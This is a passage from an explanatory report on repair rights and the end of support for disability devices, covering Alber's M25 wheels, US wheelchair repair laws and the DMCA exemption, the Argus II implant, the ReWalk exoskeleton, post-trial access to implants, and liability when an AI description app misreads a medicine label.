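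Elfy also found that the M25's security was weak enough that a stranger nearby could in principle have taken control of it. She asked her audience not to experiment on other people's chairs. Alber had correctly told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that all its wireless communication was encrypted, but encryption alone does not make a device secure.

The open-source project roll2own publishes documentation and free software for the M25. Its contributors object to paywalls and to maintenance tools that only dealers can use, and they want the wheels to stay usable if the maker withdraws the app. Their software also offers functions that Alber's consumer app lacks, such as reading raw sensor data, but they warn that using it may void the warranty.

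Alber's most direct public response concerns security. In a safety notice dated 14 August 2026, Alber (2026) reported two attempts to hack the M25, neither with serious consequences. The company told owners of wheels shipped before 2021 to install an update that switches off remote control and cruise control. Owners of newer wheels keep both functions but were told to remove the labels used for pairing and store them somewhere safe. Switching off a function that a stranger could abuse is a reasonable precaution if the older wheels cannot be made secure. But their owners lose functions they may have paid for because of Alber's weak design, and in the notice Alber neither offers them a refund nor addresses Elfy's complaint about prices.

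### The American repair market

National Seating & Mobility and Numotion dominate the supply of powered wheelchairs in the United States. Private equity investors own both companies, and each has an estimated annual revenue of more than $400 million. In a 2022 survey by PIRG, a consumer advocacy network, 40% of wheelchair users reported waiting seven weeks or longer for a repair. PIRG campaigns for repair laws, and people with a bad experience were probably more likely to answer. However, South Seattle Emerald's *'Mobility Is a Human Right'* (2025) reports similar delays from a 2022 study, in which repairs typically took four to seven weeks.

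Some people wait far longer. Casey Moore, who works for a spinal injury organisation in Oregon, told Mother Jones that one repair took four months in 2023 and the next took six. Sarah Metsch of Colorado waited three and a half months for a repair that needed no parts and took two minutes. Marsha Cutting's wheelchair kept stopping without warning, once in the middle of a street in downtown Seattle. She corresponded with the manufacturer for seven months before she got a new chair.

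Waiting for repairs can also damage people's health. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a repair bill, *SB 1384* (2024), describes users who have to stay in bed until their wheelchairs work again, which raises their risk of complications and a hospital stay.

Both suppliers acknowledged delays in 2022 but said that quick repairs were the norm, and Numotion said that repairs were unprofitable. Neither replied when Mother Jones asked again in 2025. If repairs do lose money, the companies have little reason to employ more technicians, and payers who set low rates share the blame for delays. But that makes it harder to explain why the companies refuse to sell parts to people who would do the repairs themselves. One possible reason is that a customer who never comes back for repairs may buy her next chair elsewhere.

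Trained staff are also scarce. California lost half of its certified suppliers of complex wheelchairs in five years, according to figures the bill's author gave the committee.

A company can keep control of repairs and still do them quickly. In Germany, Alber advertises replacement of a faulty component within 48 hours and repairs within five working days. These times are the company's promises, not measured results, but swapping a whole wheel is simpler than waiting for one small part. According to Alber's *Information for Therapists and DME Dealers* (2026), customers outside Germany cannot use the 48-hour wheel exchange.

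### Copyright law and the exemption for medical devices

A technological protection measure is a software or hardware lock that controls access to a device's code, settings or data. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally makes it unlawful to bypass such a lock when it protects a copyrighted work. The program that runs a wheelchair is a copyrighted work, so the law can stop a wheelchair user from reading her chair's fault codes.

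Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions to the ban on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Applicants must show that the ban will more likely than not harm people's ability to lawfully use a particular class of works over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024).

An exemption lasts only if someone asks to renew it. In 2024, the Register recommended renewing every exemption for which she had received a petition. Nobody had petitioned for the one that let physically disabled people get past locks in video games to use alternative controllers, so it lapsed, though players may well have needed it as much as before.

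The exemption for medical devices, which include powered wheelchairs, dates from 2021. It lets people get past locks to reach files such as error logs and configuration files, but only for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. Device makers opposed its renewal in 2024, according to comments by Nathan Proctor of PIRG published in the trade magazine TechNation. Some opponents argued that it would make devices less secure.

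The FDA disagreed in a letter of 21 June 2024, *Proposed Renewal of 17 U.S.C. 1201 Exemption* (2024). Kerwin (2024), in *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption*, quotes the letter's main points. Suzanne Schwartz, a senior FDA official, wrote that getting past a lock solely for repair "would not necessarily and materially jeopardize the safety and effectiveness of medical devices". Kerwin is the lawyer for a trade association of independent repair companies, which benefit from the exemption.

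Schwartz made clear that the FDA's support did not extend to modifying devices. DOTmed's *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption* (2024) quotes her as saying that repair restores a device to its "original specifications" or to authorised changes to them. A modified device, by contrast, may behave in ways that neither the maker nor the regulator has assessed. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that any particular modification is dangerous. Alber already sells 8.5 km/h as a normal setting, so an owner who chose that speed would stay within limits the company considers acceptable. Even so, an American who got past the payment lock to reach that speed probably could not rely on the exemption, because nothing was broken.

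The exemption removes one legal risk for owners, but it does not require the maker to supply a password, manual or part. Section 1201's separate ban on supplying tools for getting past locks still applies, so an owner who cannot write such a tool may have difficulty finding one.

The exemption's future is also uncertain. According to *Copyright Development* (2024), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, a federal appeals court ruled in June 2024 that device makers could challenge the exemption under the law on how agencies make rules, overturning a lower court's decision. The ruling settled only whether the case could go ahead. The exemption will expire in October 2027 unless it is renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17* announces that the next round has begun, with a simplified process for renewing exemptions until October 2030.

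### State repair laws

Right-to-repair laws address the practical obstacles by requiring makers to give owners and independent repairers the parts, tools, manuals and software needed for repairs. Colorado passed the first such US law for powered wheelchairs in 2022. The table compares five states, using New Mobility, the California committee and the law firm Faegre Drinker's 2026 survey, *Unlocking the Right to Repair*. California's row describes the bill as it stood in June 2024.

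| State and date | Devices covered | What makers must supply | Limits and exemptions | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, in force January 2023 | Powered wheelchairs | Parts, software, tools, manuals | Much like the other states | Mainly owners, through private lawsuits |
| California, for chairs sold or in use from January 2025 | Powered wheelchairs | The same, plus what is needed to reset security locks | Some parts that need programming, calibration or a clinician; trade secrets that repair does not require | Attorney general, district attorneys, injured people |
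| Maryland, enacted May 2025 | Powered wheelchairs | The same, with free software tools that work offline | Discontinued parts; trade secrets that repair does not require | Attorney general |
| Nevada, passed May 2025 | Powered and manual wheelchairs, scooters, power-assist devices | Parts, tools, manuals | Discontinued parts; trade secrets; some existing dealer agreements | Attorney general |
| Washington, in force July 2025 | Wheelchairs and other mobility devices | Parts, tools, manuals | Unavailable parts; trade secrets; some existing agreements | Attorney general |

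Mother Jones also counts Oregon among the states with strong wheelchair repair laws. Faegre Drinker's July 2026 list is incomplete, since it omits Oregon's and California's wheelchair laws. Florida's House and New York's Senate each passed a wheelchair repair bill unanimously in 2025, but Faegre Drinker lists no such law for either state. The Florida House of Representatives later considered another bill, *CS/HB 487* (2026), which expressly counted passwords and security codes among the documents a maker must supply.

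The laws are strictest on price. In Maryland, makers must offer independent repairers terms equivalent to those they give authorised ones, charge no more than the suggested retail price for parts and provide manuals essentially free. In Nevada, makers may offer training to independent repairers but cannot require it as a condition of access. In Washington, a maker with no authorised repairers can charge only what it costs to prepare and deliver a part, excluding research and development.

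California's exemption for parts that need programming is harder to interpret. It applies to chairs covered by certain rules of the state's Medicaid programme. After the exemption, the committee lists parts including batteries, chargers, floor mats and non-programmable joysticks. None of these obviously needs programming, so they are probably the parts that remain available to everyone. If so, a user could replace her own battery but would still need an authorised supplier for a part that has to be calibrated.

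Enforcement varies more between states than the makers' duties do. A California maker that knowingly breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to $2,500 per wheelchair for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones, capped at $250,000. People injured by a violation can also sue. In Colorado, New Mobility expected the state to treat a refusal as an unfair trade practice, but Faegre Drinker finds no specific enforcement mechanism or civil penalty in the statutes and describes private lawsuits as the remedy. It describes the newer laws elsewhere as enforceable only by the attorney general. An attorney general can put more pressure on a large company than one customer can, but may not act on an individual complaint, such as one about a missing joystick.

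The laws also share a limit with the copyright exemption, in that they cover repair but not modification. California defines repair as returning a wheelchair to the maker's safety and performance specifications. A user therefore gains a right to the parts and software needed to make her chair work as it did when new, but not to the tools to change how it works.

### Whether repairs have become faster

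David Ortiz, a Colorado legislator who uses a wheelchair and sponsored the state's law, said the main test would be whether repair times fell. There is little evidence on whether they have. PIRG's survey predates the law, so it provides a baseline but cannot show an effect. Mother Jones' report, published more than two and a half years after the law took effect, includes users' hopes for repair laws but does not compare waiting times before and after. Reiskin doubted from the start that all makers would hand over their codes and expected users would have to sue.

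How much time a repair law can save depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a repair takes seven weeks: two until a technician visits to diagnose the fault, two for the insurer's approval, two for the part to arrive and one for the fitting appointment. An owner who can diagnose the fault, buy the part and fit it herself waits only two weeks, for the part. If she needs her insurer to pay, she waits four. If she also needs someone else to do the work and the only nearby repairer is the original supplier, the law may not save her any time.

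Insurance may therefore matter as much as access to parts. Matthew Clark, who lives in Washington and has mended his wheelchairs since childhood with his father's help, calls repair laws a "stopgap solution" and would much rather his insurance paid. On the day Colorado's repair law took effect, the state was also barred from requiring prior authorisation for repairs to complex chairs. This should help people with public insurance, but will make it harder to tell which law shortened any waits. A useful study would record the date of each step, from the first call to the finished repair, in states with and without these laws.

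### The safety argument for locks

The main argument against repair laws is that people could hurt themselves or others. The National Coalition for Assistive & Rehab Technology, which represents suppliers and makers of complex wheelchairs, accepts that slow repairs are a widespread problem but argues that properly trained professionals who know the products should service powered chairs.

The safety argument is stronger for some repairs than for others. A badly fitted brake or wrongly calibrated joystick could injure someone, but a new armrest or battery charger of the right type poses much less risk. Professionals can also make mistakes. Cutting told Mother Jones that repair errors by one of the two big suppliers led to one of her chairs being scrapped, and she found no official certification or training for wheelchair repairers in Washington. Faegre Drinker notes that in 2021 the Federal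 Trade Commission found many of the reasons that makers of all kinds of products gave for restricting repair less persuasive than the one based on their intellectual property rights.

Settings are harder to judge than parts, because a user can change a setting in seconds and may not notice the effect until she is on a slope. Alber's documents for the M25 are detailed enough to compare each setting's possible effects on a user with the rules on who may change it.

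| Setting or function | Effect on safety | Who can change or use it |
|---|---|---|
| Motor force | Too much on level ground can tilt the chair backwards slightly | Trained dealer or therapist |
| How long the motor helps after each push | Too long indoors can cause collisions | Trained dealer or therapist |
| How sharply cruise control slows (on the version with a control dial) | Slowing too fast on a slope can tip a user with a weak trunk out of the chair | Trained dealer or therapist |
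| Assisted speed up to 6 km/h | A lower limit may suit inexperienced or cognitively impaired users | Trained dealer or therapist |
| Assisted speed up to 8.5 km/h | Harder to stop | Anyone who pays €99.99, unless a dealer or therapist has set a lower limit |
| Learning mode | Gentler response for new users | Anyone with the remote or the €99.99 app function |
| Hill-hold | Holds the chair on a slope for five seconds while the user moves her hands | Anyone with the remote or the €99.99 app function |
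| Push counter | None | Anyone who pays €9.99 |

The top four settings can put a user in danger, so requiring some training before anyone changes them is reasonable. Alber warns dealers and therapists not to share the access code for these settings or change anything whose effect they are unsure of. But the restriction also burdens capable users. Once a dealer has programmed the wheels individually, the owner can't switch back to one of Alber's ready-made driving profiles without a reset in the restricted part of the app. Someone with a muscle-wasting disease may need the wheels made more sensitive every few months, and each change could mean another appointment.

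The higher speed does affect safety. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a chair at 8.5 km/h has about twice the energy it has at 6 km/h and, with the same braking force, needs about twice the distance to stop. There may also be legal reasons for the lower limit. Alber's catalogue shows that another of its drives needs individual approval and insurance to exceed 6 km/h. A copy of the M25 manual on Libble, a site that hosts product manuals, says that buyers of the faster setting must obey their country's traffic rules.

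Payment is a poor safety check, because a customer who can pay €99.99 may not be able to control a faster chair. The 6 km/h limit applies only to the motors' help, so a strong user can push past it on her own, and the wheels do not slow down automatically downhill. If Alber thought 8.5 km/h too dangerous for most people, it could ask a therapist to approve the change. The therapist's limit already addresses safety, so the payment lock protects only revenue.

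Charging for learning mode and hill-hold is harder to defend, because both make the wheels safer. An owner with neither the remote nor the paid app function cannot turn on either feature. She also cannot switch between the gentler and stronger levels of assistance, because the wheels have no button for it.

Locks that keep strangers out are essential. In 2025, the Japanese wheelchair maker WHILL learned that two of its models did not check who was connecting to them over Bluetooth. Someone nearby could drive the chair, override its speed limits and change its settings, according to a US government advisory summarised in *Hacking Wheelchairs over Bluetooth* (Schneier, 2026). *CVE-2025-14346* (INCIBE, 2026), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's record of the flaw, rates it critical, at 9.8 out of 10 on one standard scale. In a researchers' video reviewed by SecurityWeek, a cybersecurity news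 site, an attacker drove a WHILL chair off a flight of stairs at high speed.

WHILL released a fix in late December 2025 and began a recall of one of the models. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1827-2026* (2026), a copy of the recall record, lists the recall as Class I, the FDA's most serious category.

The flaws in WHILL's and Alber's products do not justify locking owners out of their own chairs. A maker could give each owner a unique key that strangers cannot obtain and that lets the owner read every fault code and setting. For changes that could throw someone out of the chair, the app could explain the risk, limit how far the setting can move and offer a quick way back to the last safe configuration. Some users will want to go beyond those limits, as people who build their own insulin systems do, and a maker can reasonably refuse to support that.

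Makers also fear that customers will blame them for other people's mistakes. Under California's bill, a maker is not liable for damage from a faulty repair by an owner or independent repairer, but people can still bring product liability claims against it.

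## What happens when the maker ends support

A legal right to buy spare parts does not help once nobody makes them. Maryland and Nevada exempt discontinued parts from their repair laws, so the owner of a discontinued wheelchair model may have to replace the whole chair because one part is unavailable. People with implants and exoskeletons are at even greater risk, because these devices have so few users that other firms have little reason to make compatible parts.

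### What a device needs after the sale

Powered devices depend on working batteries, and those batteries need regular care. According to an FDA recall record covering 350 ReWalk exoskeletons, owners should fully charge the machine at least once a week and unplug both batteries before storing it for more than seven days.

A device can also stop working because a part breaks. The Argus II, an implant that gives some blind people limited vision, depends on a camera in a pair of glasses and a video processor outside the body. If the processor fails, the implant is useless even if it is undamaged.

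Software needs upkeep even when the device stays the same. Lifeward, the maker of the ReWalk, says on its *For Patients* page that the current model comes with its own phone app, and any app will eventually stop working on new phones unless somebody updates it. Many AI products also need a server, a remote computer that processes requests and sends back the results.

A device also needs people who understand it. In *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice* (Parsons, Mwobobia and colleagues, 2026), 13 American doctors who treat patients with devices that stimulate or record from the nervous system described relying on company representatives to solve faults and adjust treatment settings. One doctor pointed out that drugs eventually become generic, so research on them can go ahead without the original maker, but most devices do not become generic.

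Losing any one of the things a device depends on can disable it. Suppose it needs a special battery, a spare part, an app, a server and a trained technician, and each has a 3% chance per year of becoming unavailable for good. Each then has a 74% chance of lasting ten years (0.97^10). If they fail independently, the chance that all five last that long is only 22% (0.97^50). Replacing the special battery with one that any shop sells would raise that chance to about 30%. In practice the five are not independent, since a bankruptcy can make them all unavailable at once.

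### The Argus II retinal implant

The Argus II was for people with late-stage retinitis pigmentosa, a rare inherited disease that destroys the light-sensing cells of the retina. Its processor turned the camera's pictures into electrical pulses, which the implant delivered to the retina. Users saw patterns of light and dark.

Second Sight, the American company that made the Argus II retinal implant, won European approval in 2011 and US approval in February 2013. FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption (HDE)* (2013) records the US approval, which came through a special route for rare conditions that requires a maker to show probable benefit but not full effectiveness. Patients had to be willing and able to attend follow-up, device fitting and visual rehabilitation, which they could do only while someone offered those services.

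LIMSWiki's *Argus retinal prosthesis* puts the US price of Second Sight's retinal implant at about $150,000 before surgery and training. More than 350 people worldwide received the implant. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* notes that Second Sight's website called the device "ever-improving" and promised users that it could take future hardware and software upgrades.

Second Sight began phasing out the Argus II in 2019 to focus on Orion, an implant placed directly on the brain that could help people with more kinds of blindness. In March 2020 it announced that it was winding down and laying off more than 80 of its 108 employees, and it stopped offering upgrades.

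Most of what is known about how users learned that support had ended comes from an investigation by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (2022). Ross Doerr received his implant in 2019 and remembered seeing Christmas tree lights that winter. In early 2020 he learned that he was eligible for a software upgrade, but then he heard rumours about the maker, Second Sight, and called his vision therapist. She told him that the staff had just lost their jobs and that he would not be getting the upgrade. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes*, Doerr said that Second Sight contacted none of its patients after its financial difficulties.

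The company avoided bankruptcy and went back to work on Orion. Studies had resumed by November 2020, when an Argus II user's processor shattered and he had to appeal to other people to find a refurbished one. Second Sight told the magazine that it still had a limited number of external parts and gave "virtual support" to doctors, but no longer did repairs.

Users may have little warning before their system fails. According to an extract on Science Friday, Barbara Campbell had had her implant for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was changing trains in the New York subway, and the patches of light and dark she saw with it disappeared. A failed implant can stay in the eye, where it may cause medical complications and interfere with MRI scans, or a surgeon can remove it, which may be risky and painful.

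Since then the technology has changed hands several times. Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, a maker of drug-releasing implants, and the combined company became Vivani Medical in 2022. Before the merger, the combined company's future chief executive said that it would try to do what was "right from an ethical perspective" about existing devices, but called Second Sight's past "simply not relevant to the new future." Vivani put the vision business into a subsidiary, Cortigent. In July 2026, ClearOne (2026), a Nasdaq-listed company, announced a merger with Cortigent. Vivani Medical (2026) expected the merger to close in the third quarter of that year.

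The prospects for Argus II users look poor. The FDA's record now lists Cortigent as the holder of the approval, so a user with a broken processor would have to start there. *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) reports that Cortigent had no operating revenue, that it lost $2.2 million in 2024, and that its auditors doubted it could stay in business. Its merger partner, ClearOne, had already sold its conferencing business and ended 2025 with $220,000 in unrestricted cash. The merger should raise $10 million to $15 million, which Koff expects to pay for early work on Orion, the product that replaced Argus II, but not for a full trial. Unless somebody sets money aside for Argus II users, support for their implants will have to compete with Orion for funding.

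### The ReWalk exoskeleton

In 2009 a fall in a horse race paralysed Michael Straight, an American jockey, from the chest down. The racing community raised money for a ReWalk, which cost about $100,000, and he took it home in November 2015 after months of training. He walked about 1,000 steps at a time, two or three times a week. He told the Sun Journal that it was good exercise, stopped his leg spasms and helped to regulate his bowel and bladder.

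In June 2024 the watch that controls Straight's machine stopped working because a wire had come loose from the watch's battery. TechSpot, a technology news site, estimated that soldering it back would have cost next to nothing. Lifeward, formerly ReWalk Robotics, told Straight that it no longer worked on machines more than five years old.

Straight offered to do the repair himself and asked where to find the parts. His contact at the company suggested searching the internet. He found a battery but not the piece that connected it to the watch. He called five times and left four messages, then tried again from his wife's phone. Nobody called back. After three months he went to a local television station. Lifeward responded soon after the story ran and sent him a replacement watch overnight.

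Larry Jasinski, the chief executive, apologised. He said the company had the five-year rule because the FDA had approved the device for that period, and that he had made an exception because the repair was minor and would not materially affect the machine's structure. That test is sensible, but the company could have applied it in June. A technician who asked what had broken would have learned that the fault was in a watch, not in a weight-bearing leg joint.

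Jasinski still encouraged Straight to buy a newer model. Medicare had begun to pay 80% of the price, leaving buyers to pay about $20,000. Its rules did not cover people with spinal injuries as high as Straight's, but Jasinski was confident that Medicare would approve him and said Lifeward would press the claim. Straight said the experience had made him more likely to choose another company.

### Why old devices are expensive to support

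*Exoskeleton Retirement and Planned Obsolescence*, published by the trade site Exoskeleton Report, defends Lifeward's general position. The article, written by someone with 15 years of experience in manufacturing, explains how supporting an old product gets harder each year. Suppliers stop making its motors and controllers, and the price of any remaining parts rises as orders shrink. The people who knew how to assemble the machine leave, so the company has to train others to work on a product it no longer sells. The special tools may also be gone.

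Support costs more per machine as fewer people use it. If a maker spends $200,000 a year on a technician and a stock of old parts, that comes to about $570 per machine when 350 are in use and about $5,700 when only 35 are. The remaining users also have the oldest and least reliable machines.

Second Sight's finances were probably tight for the same reason. If all 350 Argus II recipients had paid the full US price, the company would have taken in about $52 million over nine years, or less than $6 million a year. That was not enough to sustain a firm with 108 employees, let alone guarantee decades of repairs.

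These are good reasons why a maker cannot support every model forever, but they do not justify refusing a cheap repair or explain why patients had to find out for themselves that their implants would no longer be supported. Letters to 350 people would have cost very little. A company that can no longer afford to keep technicians can still publish its wiring diagrams and list the standard parts that fit.

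The Exoskeleton Report article suggests four ways to deal with old machines: planned retirement, maintenance subsidies, incentives to upgrade and independent repair centres. Repair centres look like the best option for faults like Straight's, since any competent electronics workshop could have fixed the wire with the right information. An upgrade offer might suit an exoskeleton owner who can afford it, but it is a poor solution for someone with an implant, because each upgrade may mean another operation.

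### When the end of support counts as abandonment

Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asked what responsibility a company has for keeping devices working once they become part of people. A panel set out to answer part of this question after a Royal Society meeting in September 2023. Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (2024), searched the medical literature and found 734 articles, only seven of which dealt with abandonment. The panel of 11, which included doctors, ethicists, engineers and two people with implants, then agreed on a definition of abandonment by discussion.

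Under this definition, abandonment involves three kinds of failure. The first is failing to give patients the fundamentals of informed consent. The second is failing to meet reasonable responsibilities for medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime, which is how long the maker says it should last. The third is failing to address immediate needs that could make the device unsafe or ineffective. The panel treats research trials separately because whether abandonment has occurred in a trial depends on the circumstances. The table applies the three conditions to the two cases, on the reading that any one failure is enough.

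| Failure | Argus II | ReWalk |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Unclear. The company advertised future upgrades, but the published accounts do not show what patients heard before surgery about the risk of losing support | Unclear. Straight expected an easy repair when he called, which suggests that he did not know about the five-year limit |
| Reasonable support within the labelled lifetime | Yes, at least for recent patients. Doerr lost his therapist and his upgrade within about a year of surgery | No. The machine was more than eight years old and the limit was five |
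| Immediate needs | Yes, for the user who had to find his own processor | Yes for three months, until the new watch arrived |

The Argus II fits the definition fairly clearly. The ReWalk falls outside it on a strict reading, because the panel wrote about implants and an exoskeleton is taken off after each session. Okun and colleagues accept that some of the same issues apply to devices outside the body but think these devices raise fewer concerns. Losing one can still be serious. Straight said it "was like being paralyzed all over again."

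The ReWalk case also shows a weakness in the condition about labelled lifetimes. A maker that labels its product for five years has no obligation under this condition after that, even if the device could work for fifteen, so a short label protects the company. The condition about immediate needs would close this gap if it applied for as long as the patient uses the device, but the panel's summary does not make clear whether it does. A better rule would base the support period on how long people actually use such devices and require the maker to state that period before the sale.

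Okun and colleagues hope their definition will help people write guidelines and laws, but it does not bind any company or require anyone to pay. Whether a patient can sue is a separate question.

### What trial participants are owed when the trial ends

People who try an experimental implant have less protection than customers, because the device may never go on sale. Okun and colleagues say that the failure of a trial is not abandonment. A team that stops because an implant is dangerous or useless is protecting its participants. But the panel requires researchers to tell participants beforehand that the trial could stop for such reasons, notify them if it does, and direct them to other treatment that meets accepted standards.

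What the team owes a participant is less clear when the implant works. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes how a participant can lose a working implant when the battery runs down after the trial. The insurer may refuse to pay for a replacement because the device is still experimental, and the maker may have stopped producing compatible hardware or gone out of business. The condition, which no other treatment had relieved, then returns. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues, 2024), a developer describes a similar case, in which a person with paralysed arms and legs had to give up an exoskeleton controlled through a brain implant when the trial finished.

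Okun and colleagues also describe "shelving", in which a trial shows that a device works but a licensing dispute or a change in commercial strategy keeps it from patients. This is legal, and nothing requires a company to offer a treatment that its own trial has shown to work.

Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, researchers and sponsors should arrange before a trial to provide for participants who will still need a treatment that helped them. In practice, participants generally have no assurance of continued treatment or maintenance, Lázaro-Muñoz, Pham and colleagues write in *Post-trial access in implanted neural device research*. The group interviewed 23 researchers and 21 participants in implant trials. *Consent in flux* (2026), which summarises the interviews, reports "no clear standard" on whether people should keep their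 implants or have them removed.

Parsons, Skolnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, interviewed 16 Americans, who supported continued access to devices after a trial and thought that companies, doctors, university researchers, insurers and patients should share the work and cost of upkeep. Only half had implants, and the rest had experience of things like brain scans or magnetic stimulation, so many had never faced losing support for an implant themselves. Sharing the cost among five parties may also be less fair than it sounds, because any of them can wait for the others to pay unless a contract gives each a definite share.

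Fleeting and colleagues report preliminary results from a nationally representative survey in which 77% of respondents rejected the idea that participants should be solely responsible for maintaining a beneficial device after a trial. The disagreement is over who should pay instead, which the question leaves open.

Sponsors have a reason to resist an open-ended duty of support. Cortigent has described a trial of Orion with about 60 patients. If each of them later needed $60,000 worth of parts, surgery and technical help, the total would be $3.6 million, or between a quarter and a third of what the merger with ClearOne is meant to raise. That cost could stop a small company from running the trial, which would also hurt future patients. But if a sponsor doesn't budget for it, the cost falls on the participants, who volunteered for surgery and have the least money. Before the first operation,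 sponsors could put the money in a separate fund that is protected if they go bankrupt.

Developers differ over how much benefit to promise. In 2022, van Stuijvenberg and colleagues held focus groups with 19 developers. Those working on implants for blindness expected the first ones to be temporary, and wanted volunteers who accepted their blindness and knew that a surgeon might remove the implant. Those working on implants that turn attempted speech into text, for people who are losing the ability to speak, hoped to help participants directly and to continue their studies for many years. The more useful an implant is, the more a participant loses when it stops, so a team that hopes for years of benefit needs a more detailed plan for when that happens.

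Removing a neural implant has its own dangers because it takes another operation, as *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (2025) notes. Some experimental treatments end only because the money has run out. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* (2025), a study of Dutch research ethics committees, found that how thoroughly a committee discusses removal affects the procedures participants face. A participant's protection may therefore depend on which committee reviewed the trial.

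Guidance has begun to address the loss of support. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (2026) covers what researchers should tell volunteers about care after the trial, costs, removal and the possibility of bankruptcy. Volunteers should have this information, but disclosure alone does not pay for replacement parts such as batteries. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026) concludes that the existing studies give reason to discuss support and removal in advance but "do not establish a universal legal rule."

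### Cloud services and ways to limit the harm

Captioning apps and visual description tools often run on a company's servers, and many rely on a model from a second company. If either company ended its service, the tool would stop working for every user at once. The man with the shattered Argus II processor could at least look for a second-hand one, but users cannot keep a company's server running after it shuts down.

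A lost app is usually much easier to replace than a lost implant. A blind person can install another description app the same day. The loss is greater when someone has bought glasses that work with only one service, or has stored years of phrases and a familiar voice in a communication aid. Makers can reduce the loss by giving several months' notice and letting users export their data in a form that other products can read.

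A company can also end only part of its support. It may replace a speech model with one that recognizes disabled people's speech less accurately, or switch off functions on working hardware, as Alber did with its older M25 wheels.

An app that runs entirely on the user's phone would keep working after the maker shut down its servers, at least until a phone update broke it. Even with a less accurate model, it could be a backup for reading print when the better service is no longer available.

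Escrow is a stronger protection. The maker deposits its code, designs and passwords with an independent holder, who must release them if the maker closes or ends support. A payer that buys thousands of devices could demand this in its contract. A wiring diagram in escrow might have been enough for a local repairer to fix Straight's exoskeleton. Argus II users would also have needed somebody to build processors and train therapists, so escrow would have helped them only if there was also money for that work.

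Open code can become available while a company is still operating. If Alber withdrew its app, people with some technical skill could use the roll2own documentation to keep the wheels usable. It would be much riskier for amateurs to write software that controls the current in somebody's eye, and few doctors would agree to use it.

A company that takes over a device maker can preserve everything, including the staff, if it wants the product. *MRI (Magnetic Resonance Imaging) safety information*, from the French company Pixium Vision, sets out the conditions for safely scanning a person who has its retinal implant, PRIMA. Hospitals will need that information as long as anyone has the implant. Pixium is now part of Science Corp, an American company that has raised $400 million to expand PRIMA in Europe and prepare a US launch, according to *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*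 (Stan, 2026).

Science has also continued to follow the 38 people who received PRIMA in a trial. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) gives the company's three-year results, in which 14 of the 18 people whose vision it could assess had gained at least 15 letters on a sight test. The company has not yet explained why results for the other 20 are missing, though their implants did not necessarily fail.

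Science Corporation wanted PRIMA, whereas the company that merged with Second Sight wanted to make drug implants. Argus II users had no influence over that choice. Regulators could give implant users some protection by requiring anyone who acquires an implant's approval or patents to support its existing users.

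## Who answers when a product fails

Argus II users at least knew which company had stopped supporting their implants. When an AI tool gives a harmful answer, several companies may have contributed to that answer, and the user may be unable to prove that the tool gave it.

Suppose a public programme pays for a blind woman's visual description app, which runs on a foundation model from a different firm than the app's developer. She photographs a new bottle of blood pressure tablets and asks how many to take. The label says one a day, but the app tells her two. A few days later she faints, falls and breaks her wrist. To get anything from a complaint, she needs evidence of what the app told her, a responsible company, a law that company broke, someone who can enforce it, and a remedy worth the effort of complaining.

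### Evidence and responsibility

Two tablets a day is a plausible dose, so she probably learns of the mistake from a doctor or pharmacist. She can use the bottle to prove what the label says, but if the app spoke its answer and saved nothing, her memory is the only evidence of what she heard. A company may have a good reason to keep no record, because many blind users do not want a technology company to store photos of their medicines.

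If she complains quickly, the company's staff may try to reproduce the error, but AI models can give different answers to the same photo. If the app misreads this label one time in 20, the chance that ten attempts all come out right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The staff would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. They may also use a newer version of the model or a sharper photo than hers, so even an honest investigation could easily find nothing wrong.

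Even with proof of the wrong answer, she has to work out whom to blame. The app company can blame the model, which misread the label. The model's owner can say that the app company wrote the instructions, shrank the photo before sending it and ignored a ban on medical uses. The public programme can say that it only paid for the app. Separate firms settle these disputes through contracts that the user has not signed and usually cannot read. She may not know which model the app was using that day. The programme could have found out before it bought the app, and could have made the app company promise to keep her informed.

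### International and European law

The table lists the main laws she might turn to, depending on where she lives.

| Law | Who has duties | Who can enforce it | Use in her case |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN disability convention | Governments that have ratified it | National authorities; a UN committee in some countries | Against the government that runs the programme |
| European Accessibility Act | Businesses that sell certain products and services | Consumers, their associations and national authorities | Covers whether she can use a phone or online shop, not whether a description is right |
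| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI systems and models, and some of their customers | National authorities and the European Commission | Accessibility duty applies only to high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software, and of their components | Injured people, in court | Probably her best claim, if the app is new enough |
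| Americans with Disabilities Act | Governments, employers and businesses open to the public | Disabled people and the Justice Department | Mainly against the pharmacy or the programme |
| US medical-device law | Makers of devices with a medical purpose | The FDA | Only if the app counts as a medical device |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Only if a company acted deceptively or unfairly |

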